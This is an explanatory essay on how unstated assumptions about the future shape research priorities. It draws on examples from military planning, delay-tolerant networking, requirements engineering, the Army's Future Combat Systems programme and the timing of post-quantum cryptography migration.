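# Working assumptions about the future in research and development

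## What a working assumption about the future is

A working assumption about the future is a claim about the future that current research or plans depend on, whether or not anyone has stated it. Years may pass between the first experiments on a system and its ordinary use, so researchers have to assume something about who will use it, where, when and alongside what other equipment. For example, a team that designs a medical device for large hospitals assumes a steady electricity supply and trained staff. If the buyers turn out to be village clinics, power cuts become a serious problem that the team has never studied. The same difficulty arises in network engineering, military planning and research on the safety of artificial intelligence.

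### The definition and the test of importance

*Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) defines an assumption as "an assertion about some characteristic of the future" that underlies an organization's current operations or plans. The definition comes from military planning. From the late 1980s the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research institution in the United States, helped the US Army with Army 21, a planning exercise that looked up to 30 years ahead. The Army had been extrapolating trends into a most likely future. Dewar, Builder and colleagues thought this was reasonable during the Cold War but risky afterward, when no single future was very likely. They proposed that planners start instead from the assumptions in their existing plans, which they can know.

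Dewar and colleagues deliberately left truth out of their definition of an assumption. "The Iraqi army has 3,304 tanks" sounds like a fact, but analysts arrive at such a figure by indirect measurement. "The Russian army will be the most significant military threat to the United States" is plainly a judgment to some people, while others would argue vehemently that it is a fact. Both statements count as assumptions, so nobody can keep a belief off the list by declaring it settled. Dewar and colleagues wanted this because they expected the most serious disruption to come from judgments that an organization had come to treat as facts.

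This definition is too broad, since every plan rests on physical laws and the position of the continents. To narrow it, Dewar and colleagues call an assumption important only if the plan would have to change significantly were the assumption false. The results can look odd. One assumption behind the Army's concept for future operations was that the Army would fight alongside other nations' forces. The Army had spent a great deal of energy and money preparing for this, but the assumption failed the test because the Army's operations would stay the same if it fought a war alone. The assumption that American long-range weapons would be militarily effective passed, because the concept made little sense without them.

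Dewar's later book *Assumption-Based Planning*, which has the same title as the report, replaced "important" with "load-bearing". This is the better term because the test measures how much of the plan depends on an assumption, not how much anyone cares about it. The test also applies to research if "plan" is taken to mean the list of problems that a research programme sets out to solve. An assumption is load-bearing for the programme if its failure would put different problems on the list.

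A load-bearing assumption can still be safe. Dewar gives the example of planning a restaurant dinner for two on Friday. The plan depends entirely on the other person being free, which is doubtful for a first date but fairly certain for a spouse's birthday. Dewar and colleagues call an assumption vulnerable if a plausible event could make it false within the planning period. Planners have to set that period beforehand, because every assumption is vulnerable over an unlimited time.

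### Forecasts, hypotheses and goals

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, often with a probability, whereas a planner can rely on an assumption without having a view of its probability. In the dinner example, the plan to eat on the patio depends on warm, dry weather, and a forecast of rain on Friday morning is evidence that this assumption may be wrong. Most forecasts have no bearing on anybody's plans, and plans often depend on things that nobody has tried to forecast. Dewar and colleagues look for vulnerable assumptions by asking what could plausibly happen within the period, rather than predicting what will. They warn that technologists in particular tend to underestimate how quickly change can occur.

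Researchers test a hypothesis in a study, but they build on a working assumption without testing it there. The same claim can be either. "Most messages arrive within a second" is a hypothesis for an engineer who measures a network, and a working assumption for a colleague who writes software to run on it. The engineer's measurements will show if the hypothesis is wrong. The colleague's software may pass every test even if the assumption is wrong about the network in ten years, and the error may be discovered only when people use the software.

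Goals are harder to distinguish from assumptions, because planning documents state both in the future tense. In *The Sciences of the Artificial*, the American economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon (1969) described an artifact, or human-made thing, as an "interface" between an inner environment, its own substance and organization, and an outer environment, the surroundings in which it operates. The artifact serves its purpose if the two suit each other. A clock that withstands buffeting will serve as a ship's chronometer, and one that does not may still work on a mantelpiece at home. The third edition (Simon, 1996) treats the purpose, the artifact and the environment as separate terms. The clock's purpose is to tell the time in either place, while the clockmaker's assumption is about the conditions it will meet at sea.

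In practice people mix the two. The Army's list of assumptions said that it would prefer nonlinear operations, meaning battles without continuous front lines, because they took advantage of its strengths. That preference is a choice the Army could reverse. Dewar and colleagues conceded that several items on the list concerned the Army's own behaviour, and said they mainly wanted assumptions about things the Army had little or no control over.

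### Explicit and implicit assumptions

An explicit assumption is one that somebody has stated. A higher authority may have ordered it ("assume that NATO will still exist in 15 years"), or the planners may have chosen it themselves. An implicit assumption is one that the work depends on but does not state. Often nobody has noticed it. The Army's concept relied on having at least parity in long-range weapons with any enemy, and the planners had not noticed this. In other cases people know about the assumption but prefer not to raise it. Dewar and colleagues say the assumption that there would still be a separate Army in 15 years was of this kind.

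In the Army documents they found 23 assumptions, 15 explicit and eight implicit. They printed nine as a sample and judged only the implicit ones among them to be arguably important. This is one set of documents, assessed by the people who devised the method, so it is weak evidence of how often the pattern holds elsewhere. It is still a reason to look beyond the assumptions a plan lists.

The boundary also moves over time. Dewar describes organizations that carry out a plan successfully and then forget the assumptions that made it work. These assumptions become part of standard procedures and habits, and may become impossible to challenge because everyone accepts them. A new plan can also introduce new assumptions. In Dewar's example, a company responds to a rival with cheaper manufacturing by rebuilding its own factories in a novel way. The rebuilding stretches its finances, so the company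 now depends on interest rates staying stable for three years. Interest rates had no part in the original problem, and managers may overlook this new dependence in their enthusiasm for the plan.

### The use environment

The use environment is the conditions in which a system will be used, and it is the part of the future that matters most to designers. It is close to Simon's outer environment, but for research purposes it helps to divide it into the users, the place, the infrastructure and supplies, the other systems the new one must work with, the rules, and the date.

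A small piece of equipment shows how many of these a designer can get wrong at once. Bijker and Law (1992), in *Shaping Technology/Building Society*, included a study by the sociologist Madeleine Akrich of a solar lighting kit for less-developed countries. A French government agency had promoted the kit, partly to meet a need for lighting and partly to create a market for the French solar-cell industry. It had a panel, a storage battery and a lamp. When Akrich watched people in Africa install and use it, she found trouble in nearly every part of the use environment:

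- **Users.** The designers had left out a separate switch so that nobody could tamper with the circuit. The only switch was on the lamp itself, usually out of reach, and people found it hard to turn the light on or off.
- **Place.** The wires had a fixed length and nonstandard plugs, so installers could not easily fit the kit to rooms of different sizes.
- **Supplies.** Shops outside the capital did not stock the right fluorescent tubes or the watertight batteries.
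- **Other systems.** The kit ran on direct current, while local electricians had experience of alternating current.
- **Rules.** The contractor forbade users to call a local electrician after a breakdown, and promised to come round twice a year instead.

There were practical reasons for these choices. Direct current was cheaper because a transformer would have consumed much of the available power, and short wires protected the kit's performance. The watertight batteries and odd plugs were meant to stop people from damaging it. The manufacturers had also negotiated with the agency that donated the kits and the governments that received them, and those clients wanted a foolproof kit. Akrich herself had seen nothing significant in the plugs or the batteries before she left Paris.

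Akrich calls what the designers had done a "script". Designers, she argues, imagine users with particular skills, motives and tastes, in a world that will develop in a particular way, and build this picture into the technical content of the object. Her simplest example is a two-handled Angolan hoe, made for women who carry children on their backs. A script is thus a set of working assumptions in material form, and it constrains users. The lighting kit left its owners little choice but to be the docile users its designers had imagined. But users may also take up quite different roles, or none, so Akrich insists on moving back and forth between the designer's imagined user and the real one.

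The remaining part of the use environment is the date, which affects all the others because users, supplies and rules change while the research goes on. *The Future as a Design Problem* (Reeves, Goulden and Dingwall, 2016) starts from the observation that designers can neither know nor control the conditions in which the objects they design will be used. It draws on the sociology of expectations, which studies how announced visions of the future influence what people do in the present.

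### An example: networks without a continuous path

The Internet is an example in which we can trace how a change of assumptions changes the problems. Its basic protocols, known together as TCP/IP, work roughly as follows. The sending computer cuts data into packets, and routers pass the packets from link to link. The receiving computer reports what has arrived, so the sender can resend whatever is missing. If the next link is not immediately available, the router discards the packet.

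In *A Delay-Tolerant Network Architecture for Challenged Internets*, a 2003 conference paper, Fall listed three assumptions behind the TCP/IP Internet service: a path exists from one end to the other, the longest round trip between any two machines is not excessive, and the probability of losing a packet is small. He remarked that engineers often leave these assumptions unstated.

All three assumptions held well enough for office and university networks. They fail for a spacecraft whose signals take minutes to arrive, for a satellite that passes overhead a few times a day, and for battery-powered sensors that switch their radios on less than 1% of the time. They also fail for a commuter bus with a short-range radio that picks up data at one stop and delivers it at another. Fall noted that this arrangement was already economical in some parts of the world. Other engineers had tried to preserve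 the assumptions by placing devices on bad links to "fool" the Internet protocols into treating them as good ones. Fall doubted that this would be enough for networks that are often disconnected, and designed an architecture that did not rely on the assumptions.

Such a design first needs storage. If the bus is the only connection, there is usually no complete path, and a router that discards whatever it cannot forward immediately will discard nearly everything. It has to keep messages instead, possibly for hours or days. But its storage may fill up long before the next opportunity to send, and messages waiting for tomorrow's satellite can take up the space needed by messages that could leave now.

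An Internet sender keeps a copy of its data until the receiver confirms arrival, which becomes a problem when round trips are long. Fall gives the minimum time as the round-trip time multiplied by one more than the expected number of retransmissions. With a round trip of 20 minutes and one expected retransmission, a sensor would have to keep each reading for 40 minutes. A sensor with little memory would run out of room for new readings, and it might also run out of power before any confirmation came. Fall's solution is custody transfer, in which a router that accepts a message confirms this to the previous holder and becomes responsible for delivering it. The sender can then ordinarily delete its copy. Fall argued that this need not be less reliable than end-to-end confirmation, because where machines do not last long, a message may be more likely to arrive if other machines take responsibility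 for it.

Fall also changed how destinations are named. An Internet computer normally looks up the recipient's numerical address before it sends anything. If only the destination's own network holds that address, the lookup alone may take a full round trip. Fall therefore gave each destination a two-part name, with one part for the region and one for the particular machine or service within it. Routers use the first part to forward the message to the region, where a gateway at the edge uses the second part to find the machine or service. This method is called late binding.

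Storage and custody follow directly from the three failed assumptions. Naming follows only in part, because Fall also wanted to connect networks with incompatible kinds of address, which would have required a new scheme even if delays were short. He listed other consequences too. Routers have to schedule messages over connections that open and close at different times, and they have to check who is entitled to send, because carrying unwanted traffic a long way wastes scarce capacity. Fall also wanted clocks to agree to about a millisecond, whereas the Internet requires almost no agreement. He already had a design for custody and naming, and he singled out scheduling and storage congestion as the hardest problems.

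Four years later, *Delay-Tolerant Networking Architecture* (Cerf, Burleigh and colleagues, 2007), which Fall co-wrote, listed eight assumptions in the Internet's architecture. The additions included the assumptions that every machine supports TCP/IP, that security measures at the two endpoints are sufficient, and that a single route between sender and receiver is good enough. The paper also reported that much of the research on delay-tolerant networks now centered on the problems of long-term storage, especially congestion and attacks that flood a router with traffic. This is an impression from people in the field, not a count of papers or grants, but it fits the reasoning in Fall's earlier paper, since a problem that hardly exists on a network with a continuous path had become central on networks without one.

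Cerf and colleagues set down the new architecture's own assumptions. They assumed that storage would be available throughout the network and would last until a message could be forwarded. Their third assumption, which they described as implicit, was that storing and forwarding messages is better than trying to provide a continuous connection.

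## How an assumption decides which problems count as central

A problem is central when a field gives it much of its money, people and publication space. Habit and the wishes of funders help make a problem central, but an assumption about the future can do so by logic alone. If researchers assume that the environment in which a system is used will handle something, they do not have to design the system to handle it. Software engineers express this in a short formula from requirements engineering, the work of establishing what a system must achieve in the world.

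### Assumption, specification and requirement

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson gave the formula its best-known form in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997):

K, S ⊢ R

R is the requirement, a condition the customer wants to be true in the world. K is domain knowledge, statements about the use environment that are true whatever the new machine does. S is the specification, which describes how the machine must behave where it interacts with the environment. The sign ⊢ means that K and S together are enough to prove R. A course glossary based on the paper, the University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, lists "domain knowledge" and "domain assumption" as synonyms. Zave and Jackson thus made the same choice as Dewar and colleagues, who kept facts and judgments on one list.

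The formula needs K because customers usually want an effect that the machine cannot produce directly. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, uses the example of a lift (he writes E where the joint paper has K). The customer wants the car to come to the floor where somebody has pressed a button. The control computer cannot move the car or observe its position. It can only switch a motor on and off, set the motor's direction and read a sensor at each floor. Jackson lists what the environment contributes:

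- The car starts to rise within 0.2 seconds of the motor starting in the upward direction.
- It can only travel vertically from one floor to the next.
- The sensor at a floor is on while the car is between 8.25 inches below the floor and 0.25 inches above it.
- A rising car travels a further 8 inches after the motor stops.

Given these properties, the specification is simple. The computer starts the motor upward, waits for the sensor at the right floor to come on, and switches the motor off. The car stops a quarter of an inch below the floor.

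Now suppose the brake wears and the car travels 20 inches after the motor stops. The program still meets its specification, but the car comes to rest almost a foot above the floor. The computer would have to switch the motor off earlier, at a point where the sensor gives it no information, so the engineers need another sensor or some way of calculating the car's position. If the stopping distance also varies with the number of passengers, they need to estimate the load. Stopping the car used to take one line in the program and is now a research problem, although the customer wants the same thing as before.

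K is an assumption about the future because, as Jackson points out, it has to describe the environment as it will be once the machine is installed and running. Introducing a system nearly always changes its surroundings. Jackson says that traffic patterns and human habits and skills are notoriously hard to predict, and that if the engineers predict them wrongly, K will be false.

The formula also helps define an open problem. *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* (2012) describes Zave and Jackson's view that requirements work is complete once engineers have found a suitable K and S, and that what remains is largely the technical work of implementing S. A problem is therefore open if S must do something that nobody yet knows how to build. The stronger K is, the less S has to do. When Fall removed the continuous path from K, for example, S had to include storage. It is tempting to strengthen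 K, because each favourable assumption about the future leaves fewer problems to solve and takes little effort to write down.

This has two limits. First, K and S must be consistent. *Requirements Problem and Solution Concepts for Adaptive Systems Engineering* (2015) includes this condition when it defines the engineer's task as finding a specification S, given requirements R and domain assumptions K. Without it, every inconsistent specification would count as a solution, because a contradiction proves anything. Second, K may leave no possible S. Jackson imagines a customer who wants the lift to cancel a request if the passenger who made it gets out early. No program can do this with ordinary lift equipment, which cannot tell one passenger from another. Somebody would have to change the equipment, so the problem belongs to different engineers.

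A change in K can also bring in problems that seemed unrelated to the system. Van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, a review of Jackson's work, describes a car whose handbrake releases automatically when the driver wants to start. The controller cannot detect what the driver wants, so it uses engine speed as the signal. This assumes that a driver who wants to start presses the accelerator, that the accelerator raises the engine speed, and that nothing else does. But the air conditioner also raises the engine speed, so on a hot day it could release the handbrake when the driver does not intend to move. The designers can make the controller account for the air conditioner, or they can stop using engine speed and give the driver a button. Either way, they have to consider air conditioning, which a handbrake project would normally leave out.

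Van Lamsweerde also discusses an Airbus A320 that landed on a rainy day in Warsaw. Its braking logic may have relied on the assumption that the wheels turn if and only if the aircraft is moving along the runway, which is false when the wheels slide on a film of water. He separates natural laws from two kinds of statement that deserve more suspicion. Domain hypotheses describe the world without being laws, such as "handbrakes are never used below temperatures of −50°". Expectations concern what people or other components will do, such as the driver pressing the pedal. *Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering* (2023) notes that Zave and Jackson include assumptions in domain knowledge, whereas van Lamsweerde generally treats them as prescriptions for parts of the environment. This difference matters for planning because a prescription can sometimes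 be enforced, for instance by training the drivers. Either way, van Lamsweerde says, engineers must change the linked specifications if an assumption stops being valid.

Outside software, few people could write K, S and R precisely enough for a proof. *Understanding and Modeling AI-Intensive System Development* (2021) uses the same formula but allows it to be more or less formal. In plain words, the question is whether the requirement would be met if the environment behaved as assumed and the system behaved as specified. People can sensibly ask this about a weapons programme too.

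### The Army's Future Combat Systems

Future Combat Systems was the largest and most ambitious acquisition programme the US Army had ever planned. It was meant to equip a whole brigade from scratch with crewed and robotic vehicles, drones and sensors, all joined by a wireless network. The programme was cancelled in 2009, and a year later the Army asked RAND to analyse what had happened. RAND published the analysis as *Lessons from the Army's Future Combat Systems Program* (2012).

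The programme grew out of the Army's wish to move forces faster after it was criticized for its slow deployment to Albania during the Kosovo war of 1999. It wanted to be able to send a medium-weight brigade anywhere in the world in 96 hours, so the vehicles had to fit into a C-130 transport aircraft and weigh no more than about 20 tons. At that weight they could not carry the armour of the Abrams tank they were to replace. The Army's answer, summed up in the early 2000s by the slogan "see first, decide first, engage first", was that American crews would locate the enemy before the enemy found them and fire precision weapons from a distance before anybody could ambush them.

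RAND's account does not use the requirements formula, but it fits the formula well. R was that crews would survive, S was a brigade of light vehicles joined by a network, and K was that crews would know where the enemy was before contact. The argument from K and S to R is reasonable, because an enemy who is always found and hit first has little chance to fire at thin armour. The plan depended on K because the Army wanted vehicles that were light enough to transport by air and safe enough to fight in, and early knowledge of the enemy made these aims compatible. If crews could not count on that knowledge, the Army would have had to find much better light armour or give up its deployment target.

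This assumption shaped the list of problems. The Army needed sensors, software to combine intelligence from many sources, radios and a network that reached down to small units. It also wanted to fly the vehicles around the battlefield in vertical-takeoff aircraft. As the vehicles grew heavier, such an aircraft would have had to lift about 30 tons, whereas the Marine Corps' V-22 could lift five. Heavy armour, which RAND calls a hedge against tactical surprise, became less important because the Army expected to be surprised less often. The vehicles would still have had some armour, but information was to be their main protection.

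The Army's spending shows the same priorities. In the 2002 President's Budget, it accepted a $14 billion shortfall in upgrades to its existing forces. RAND attributes the shortfall partly to early spending on science and technology for the future force and partly to the purchase of an interim force of wheeled vehicles. The $14 billion is the value of the upgrades the Army postponed, not the cost of Future Combat Systems.

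The assumption had taken hold in a series of wargames that the Army ran from 1997, usually set between 2015 and 2025. In nearly all the early games, the United States fought a well-armed state, such as a rearmed Russia or an imagined union of Iraq and Iran. The exception was a 1998 game about an insurgency in Indonesia. The Army also assumed that the qualities that would win a conventional war would be enough in any other kind of conflict, a belief RAND describes as untested. The games were meant to raise issues for discussion, but their sponsors were sometimes tempted to say that the games had validated the Army's concepts.

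The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan disproved the assumption that tactical intelligence could replace physical protection. RAND concludes that no intelligence achievable at the time could do so. The Army was slow to accept this, and the programme's operational concept did not change.

Calling early knowledge of the enemy part of K is complicated, because the programme itself was supposed to produce much of that knowledge. Jackson says that the boundary between machine and environment is relative. For people who write the core of an operating system, the rest of the computer is environment. Similarly, the vehicle designers could take the network as given, while the network engineers had to build it. Part of the network was outside the programme's control, because the main radios came from a separate programme. Managers of the radio programme worried about reports of technical trouble getting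 out, and for several years they restricted their engineers from talking to colleagues on Future Combat Systems.

The whole design depended on the network, yet RAND found that little effort went into the network's architecture in the early years, because the Army was mostly interested in the vehicles. An assumption can thus make a problem critical to a plan without leading people to treat it as central. If each group expects another to supply what the plan depends on, nobody may take on the problem until late.

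RAND's account supports the claim that a belief about future combat decided which engineering problems the Army paid people to solve. It is weaker evidence about why programmes fail. RAND also blamed immature technology, an unrealistic schedule, unsettled requirements and poor management of expectations, and it judged the Army's intent largely correct. The programme might well have failed even if the assumption had been true. RAND was writing with hindsight, for the Army, and its own analysts had helped to record the wargames.

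### Comparing problems when the future is uncertain

The requirements formula can't represent degrees of belief, only whether K is included in the argument and whether R follows. *Mixed-Variable Requirements Roadmaps* (2011) notes that Zave and Jackson's version also gives no information for comparing solutions. A research director who thinks that K will probably hold needs decision theory instead.

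Let a *world* be one way the use environment could turn out. The expected value of working on a problem is the sum, over all the worlds considered, of the probability of each world multiplied by what a solution would be worth in it:

Expected value of a problem = Σ P(world) × value of the problem in that world

People who rely on an implicit assumption act as if one of these worlds had probability 1 and all the others 0. They usually have not chosen these numbers or even written down the sum.

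An invented case shows how much an assumption can matter. A laboratory can work on only one of two problems. Problem A is how to send data faster over networks that stay connected. Problem B is how to store and forward data when connections come and go. The values are in arbitrary units.

| | Networks stay connected | Networks are often disconnected |
|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 10 | 1 |
| Problem B | 2 | 12 |

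If everyone in the laboratory takes connection for granted, A is worth 10 and B is worth 2. B looks like a niche topic, and a referee might reasonably ask why anyone would fund it. But let p be the probability of disconnection:

Expected value of A = 10(1 − p) + 1p = 10 − 9p

Expected value of B = 2(1 − p) + 12p = 2 + 10p

The two are equal when 19p = 8, so B becomes the better choice once p passes 8/19, or about 42%. This break-even probability is below one half because choosing B when networks stay connected loses 8 units, while choosing A when they do not loses 11. It equals 8 divided by the sum of 8 and 11.

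The director does not need an exact forecast to use this. If the experts' estimates of p range from 10% to 30%, they don't need to agree, since A is better throughout that range. If the estimates range from 30% to 60%, the disagreement affects the decision and is worth some effort to resolve.

How much effort to put into checking an assumption depends on the value of information, which is how much the expected result improves if you learn something before choosing. At p = 50%, A is worth 5.5 and B is worth 7, so a director who has to choose now takes B and expects 7. A director who could learn the answer first would choose A for connected networks and get 10, or B for disconnected ones and get 12. The average is 11, which is 4 units more than choosing now, so learning the answer would be worth up to 4 units of money or delay.

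| Chance of disconnection | Expected value of A | Expected value of B | Value of knowing the answer first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| 20% | 8.2 | 4 | 2.2 |
| 42% (break-even) | 6.2 | 6.2 | 4.6 |
| 50% | 5.5 | 7 | 4 |
| 80% | 2.8 | 10 | 1.6 |

Knowing whether disconnection will happen is most valuable at the break-even point, where the choice is closest. It has no value at 0%, which explains why implicit assumptions last. A laboratory that has never considered disconnection in effect puts its chance at 0%, so it sees no reason to spend anything on finding out. If the true chance is 50%, the laboratory works on A and can expect 5.5 instead of 7. It would never commission a study to learn the answer, even though knowing it would raise its expected result to 11, a larger gain than a careful director would get.

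Real studies are less reliable than this. Suppose a survey of future networks will point to the right world 80% of the time, whichever world it is, and p is again 50%. If the survey points to connected networks, the chance of disconnection falls to 20% and A is worth 8.2. If it points to disconnected networks, the chance rises to 80% and B is worth 10. The average is 9.1, so the survey is worth 2.1 units, about half as much as a certain answer. A survey that is right less than 11/19 of the time, or about 58%, is worth nothing here because the director would choose B whatever it found.

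The Army's wargames could have served as surveys of this kind. A game in which the network failed or the enemy hid among civilians might have changed what the Army thought it should work on. RAND complains that the Army's games entrenched the concepts instead of testing them, which left the Army with little information for the money. Nobody can calculate the break-even probability for Future Combat Systems from RAND's account without estimating what better armour and better networks would each have been worth in each kind of war.

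Real research programmes often lack such estimates, and the numbers can give a false impression of precision. A more serious weakness is that the calculation covers only worlds that somebody has thought of. If nobody has thought of disconnected networks, the table has no column for them, and careful estimates in the other columns will not reveal the omission. The calculation is useful for weighing an assumption that somebody has already noticed. It also treats the choice as all or nothing, whereas a larger funder could support some work on both problems.

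### When it is reasonable to fix an assumption

Researchers may object that they have to hold some assumptions about the future fixed. A team that reconsiders them every month will not finish anything, and most useful results began with somebody deciding to ignore a complication. The requirements formula supports this objection. Jackson explains that a specification lets programmers reason about their software without mentioning the environment or the customer's wishes. One group can study how lifts behave while another writes the program. This division of labour is possible only if K stays the same while the second group works.

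The same division makes it hard for the programmers to notice when K fails, so somebody else has to watch the environment. The programmers check only S, and all their tests would still pass in the lift with the worn brake.

*What are requirements?* (Easterbrook, 2004), a draft textbook chapter, describes two extremes among developers. Some freeze the requirements early and work in isolation. This gives them a good deal of control, but the product may be useless by the time they deliver it. Others expect the requirements to change, so they refuse to write them down and risk a chaotic project that never converges on anything useful. Easterbrook thinks a team should write a problem statement but never treat it as fixed, and plan for periodic changes. He adds that perfecting the statement may take more effort than it is worth, except in cases such as large safety-critical systems.

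He also accepts that designers may assume something they know will sometimes be false to simplify the design. His example is a door that opens when somebody types a valid password. Only authorized people should get in, so the system relies on them to remember their passwords and keep them secret. That may work in an office. In a care home for the elderly, where residents forget and share their passwords, the same software would meet its specification but fail to keep anyone out. The designers have done nothing wrong if they restrict the system to offices and record why, but a later buyer may not know about the restriction.

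For the invented laboratory, the objection succeeds when a definite answer about disconnection costs more than it is worth. While p is below the break-even point, that answer is worth 11p units, or 0.55 units at p = 5%. If getting it costs 1 unit, in money and lost time, the laboratory should assume connected networks and carry on with A. The same is true for any p below 1/11, or about 9%. But the laboratory can know this only if it has considered p. A team that has examined an assumption and found it unlikely to fail is in a different position from one that has never examined it, even though both may do the same work for the next year.

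Fixing an assumption is also safer when the results would still be useful if it proved false. Suppose a solution to A would be worth 9 units on disconnected networks instead of 1, perhaps because the method of compressing data works on any network. The break-even probability then rises from 42% to about 73%, so the laboratory can assume connection over a much wider range of forecasts. Mathematical results and general-purpose tools often remain useful in this way, much more so than a vehicle designed around a weight limit.

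The last consideration is how easily a team can change its plans. The Army based its interim force, later called Stryker, on an existing Canadian vehicle. It had a contract by November 2000 and sent its first Stryker brigade to Iraq in late 2003, so any assumptions behind the purchase had only about three years to fail before soldiers were using the vehicles. Future Combat Systems needed far longer to develop. RAND reports that officials built up ambitious expectations in Congress and among the public early on, which made it difficult to withdraw a promised capability or relax a requirement later.

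Future Combat Systems also supports the objection. More than two years after the programme formally entered development, its detailed requirements were still undergoing major changes, and engineers struggled to design for them. The programme needed more stable specifications and more frequent review of the beliefs about war that justified them. RAND recommends that the Army periodically check whether its operational concepts are still relevant. By 2011 the Army had begun renewing them every two years instead of every five.

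## How expected dates change what is worth studying now

The invented laboratory had to weigh which kind of network people would use, but research plans also depend on when people will need a solution. A project's lead time is the time from starting research to having the solution in use, and a project with a lead time of ten years does little for a need that arises in six. Researchers who agree about what the future will look like may therefore choose different problems because they expect it at different dates. Cryptographers, for example, have known since the 1990s what kind of machine would break their systems, but not when somebody will build it.

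### Mosca's inequality

RSA, a widely used encryption method, is safe only as long as nobody can find the two prime factors of a very large public number. In the common version, RSA-2048, that number is 2,048 bits long, or about 617 digits. No known method lets an ordinary computer find the factors in a reasonable time. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor published a method that would let a quantum computer do so, but no publicly known quantum computer is large enough yet. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published standards for post-quantum cryptography, the encryption and signature methods that cryptographers expect to withstand both ordinary and quantum computers.

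Michele Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, warned that organizations have to replace their encryption before a large quantum computer exists, and sooner still if their data must stay secret for a long time. The rule that carries his name is to act if

x + y > z

where x is the number of years the data must stay secret, y is the number of years needed to migrate to new methods, and z is the number of years until a code-breaking machine exists. The secrecy period matters because an attacker can copy encrypted data today and store it until there is a machine that can read it. Security engineers call this "harvest now, decrypt later".

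Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for 10 years, migrating to new encryption takes 8 years, and a machine that can break the old encryption arrives in 15. The secrecy and migration periods add up to 18 years, which is three too many. The last record sent under the old encryption, at the end of year 8, must stay secret until year 18, but an attacker can read it from year 15, so it is exposed for three years. Records sent in the first five years are safe because they stop being sensitive before the machine arrives. The hospital could avoid the exposure by migrating in five years. A manager who compared only the migration time with the arrival date would think the hospital had seven years to spare.

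For most digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or issued a piece of software, the manager would be right. A forger needs a working machine at the time of the forgery, so x is close to zero. If z is 15, the hospital should work on encryption first and can leave signatures for later. If z is only six, the hospital will still be using the old signatures two years after the machine arrives, and a forger could send it false software updates. The hospital also won't be able to restore much of the lost secrecy, because it cannot recall records that somebody has already copied.

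An earlier expected date can change which problem comes first. Computer Weekly reported that Google was adjusting its plans so that authentication services, which verify identity, came before other migration work. Cloudflare, an Internet infrastructure company, took this as a sign that Google was worried that a code-breaking machine could exist as soon as 2030.

### Falling estimates and earlier deadlines

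Nobody can measure z directly, so researchers estimate how large the machine would have to be. Physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, make frequent errors, so a machine needs many of them to maintain one reliable "logical" qubit. Gidney and Ekerå estimated in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (2019) that breaking RSA-2048 would take 20 million physical qubits. Gidney reduced the estimate to under a million, running for less than a week, in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million* (2025), which made the same assumptions about the hardware.

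Part of this reduction came from abandoning the assumption that factoring an n-bit number takes at least n logical qubits. Gidney says researchers widely believed this because arithmetic on such numbers seemed to need a register that long. In 2024 Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher found a way to compute an approximate answer from small intermediate values, which reduced the requirement to slightly over n/2 logical qubits. Their method was very slow, using about 2 trillion Toffoli gates, a resource-intensive basic operation, compared with about 3 billion in the 2019 design. Gidney cut the gate count more than a hundredfold and saved more space by storing idle qubits more densely. None of these changes required better qubits, so an organization that estimated z only from progress in hardware would have missed them.

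More recent estimates are lower still, but they assume different hardware:

| Estimate for RSA-2048 | Physical qubits | Running time | Hardware assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | 0.1% error rate, links between neighbouring qubits |
| Gidney, 2025 | under 1 million | under a week | the same |
| *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) | under 100,000 | about a month | 0.1% error rate, a different family of error-correcting codes |
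| Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* | 22,593 | 3.14 days | "cat" qubits with almost no bit flips |

The last figure needs the most caution. Cat qubits are designed to resist bit flips, one of the two main kinds of error, and Pappalardo and colleagues assume that each qubit flips only about once every 100 years. They say that even two months between flips would be far longer than anything measured so far. If a bit flip came about once an hour, the machine would need some 45,000 qubits. Nearly all of these researchers work for Alice & Bob, a company that develops cat qubits.

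Estimates can also be too low for hardware that already exists. *Standard estimators cannot represent fault-tolerant workloads at measured error rates* (2026) uses error rates measured in superconducting machines. The median requirement is about 4.6 times higher than the usual single figure, and the 90% interval spans a factor of about 40. The interval is wide because the number of qubits needed rises steeply as the error rate approaches the limit at which error correction stops working. None of these estimates gives a date, which also depends on how fast engineers can build larger machines.

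Official deadlines have moved earlier over the same period. In 2022 the US government aimed to remove as much of the risk as feasible by 2035. In March 2025 a roadmap from Britain's cyber security agency, the NCSC, set targets of 2031 for high-priority upgrades and 2035 for full migration. Then a White House executive order, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), gave federal agencies until the end of 2030 to protect key establishment (the step in which two computers agree on a secret key) in their most important systems, and until the end of 2031 to protect signatures in those systems. Google set itself a deadline of 2029, and *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026) reports the same year for Microsoft and Cloudflare.

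The falling estimates clearly influenced Google, whose *Quantum frontiers may be closer than they appear* attributes the 2029 date to progress in hardware, error correction and estimates of the resources needed for factoring. The evidence that they influenced the US government is weaker. The order mentions the danger of stored data but gives no estimate of qubits, and an accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), refers only to "the accelerating quantum industry". FedScoop's *Agencies have four months to finalize quantum-ready migration plans* points out that the 2022 goal came before NIST had finished its standards, so the government may have chosen earlier dates partly because migration had become easier to plan.

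Mosca's inequality also shows why a deadline before the machine's arrival may be too late. If an agency protects its key establishment at the end of 2030 and its data must stay secret for 10 years, the data is safe only if no machine exists before the end of 2040. Ann Dunkin, a former chief information officer of the US Department of Energy, told FedScoop that 2031 was "too late", citing the harvesting of data. NIST says that the present deadlines already leave little margin because the suppliers and standards bodies that agencies depend on must also migrate.

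Outsiders may soon find it harder to follow how quantum attacks on cryptography improve. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) estimate that a quantum computer with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could break the signatures that protect Bitcoin in minutes. They published a mathematical proof that they have circuits for such an attack, but not the circuits. They argue that researchers should keep publishing estimates while withholding the details of improved attacks.
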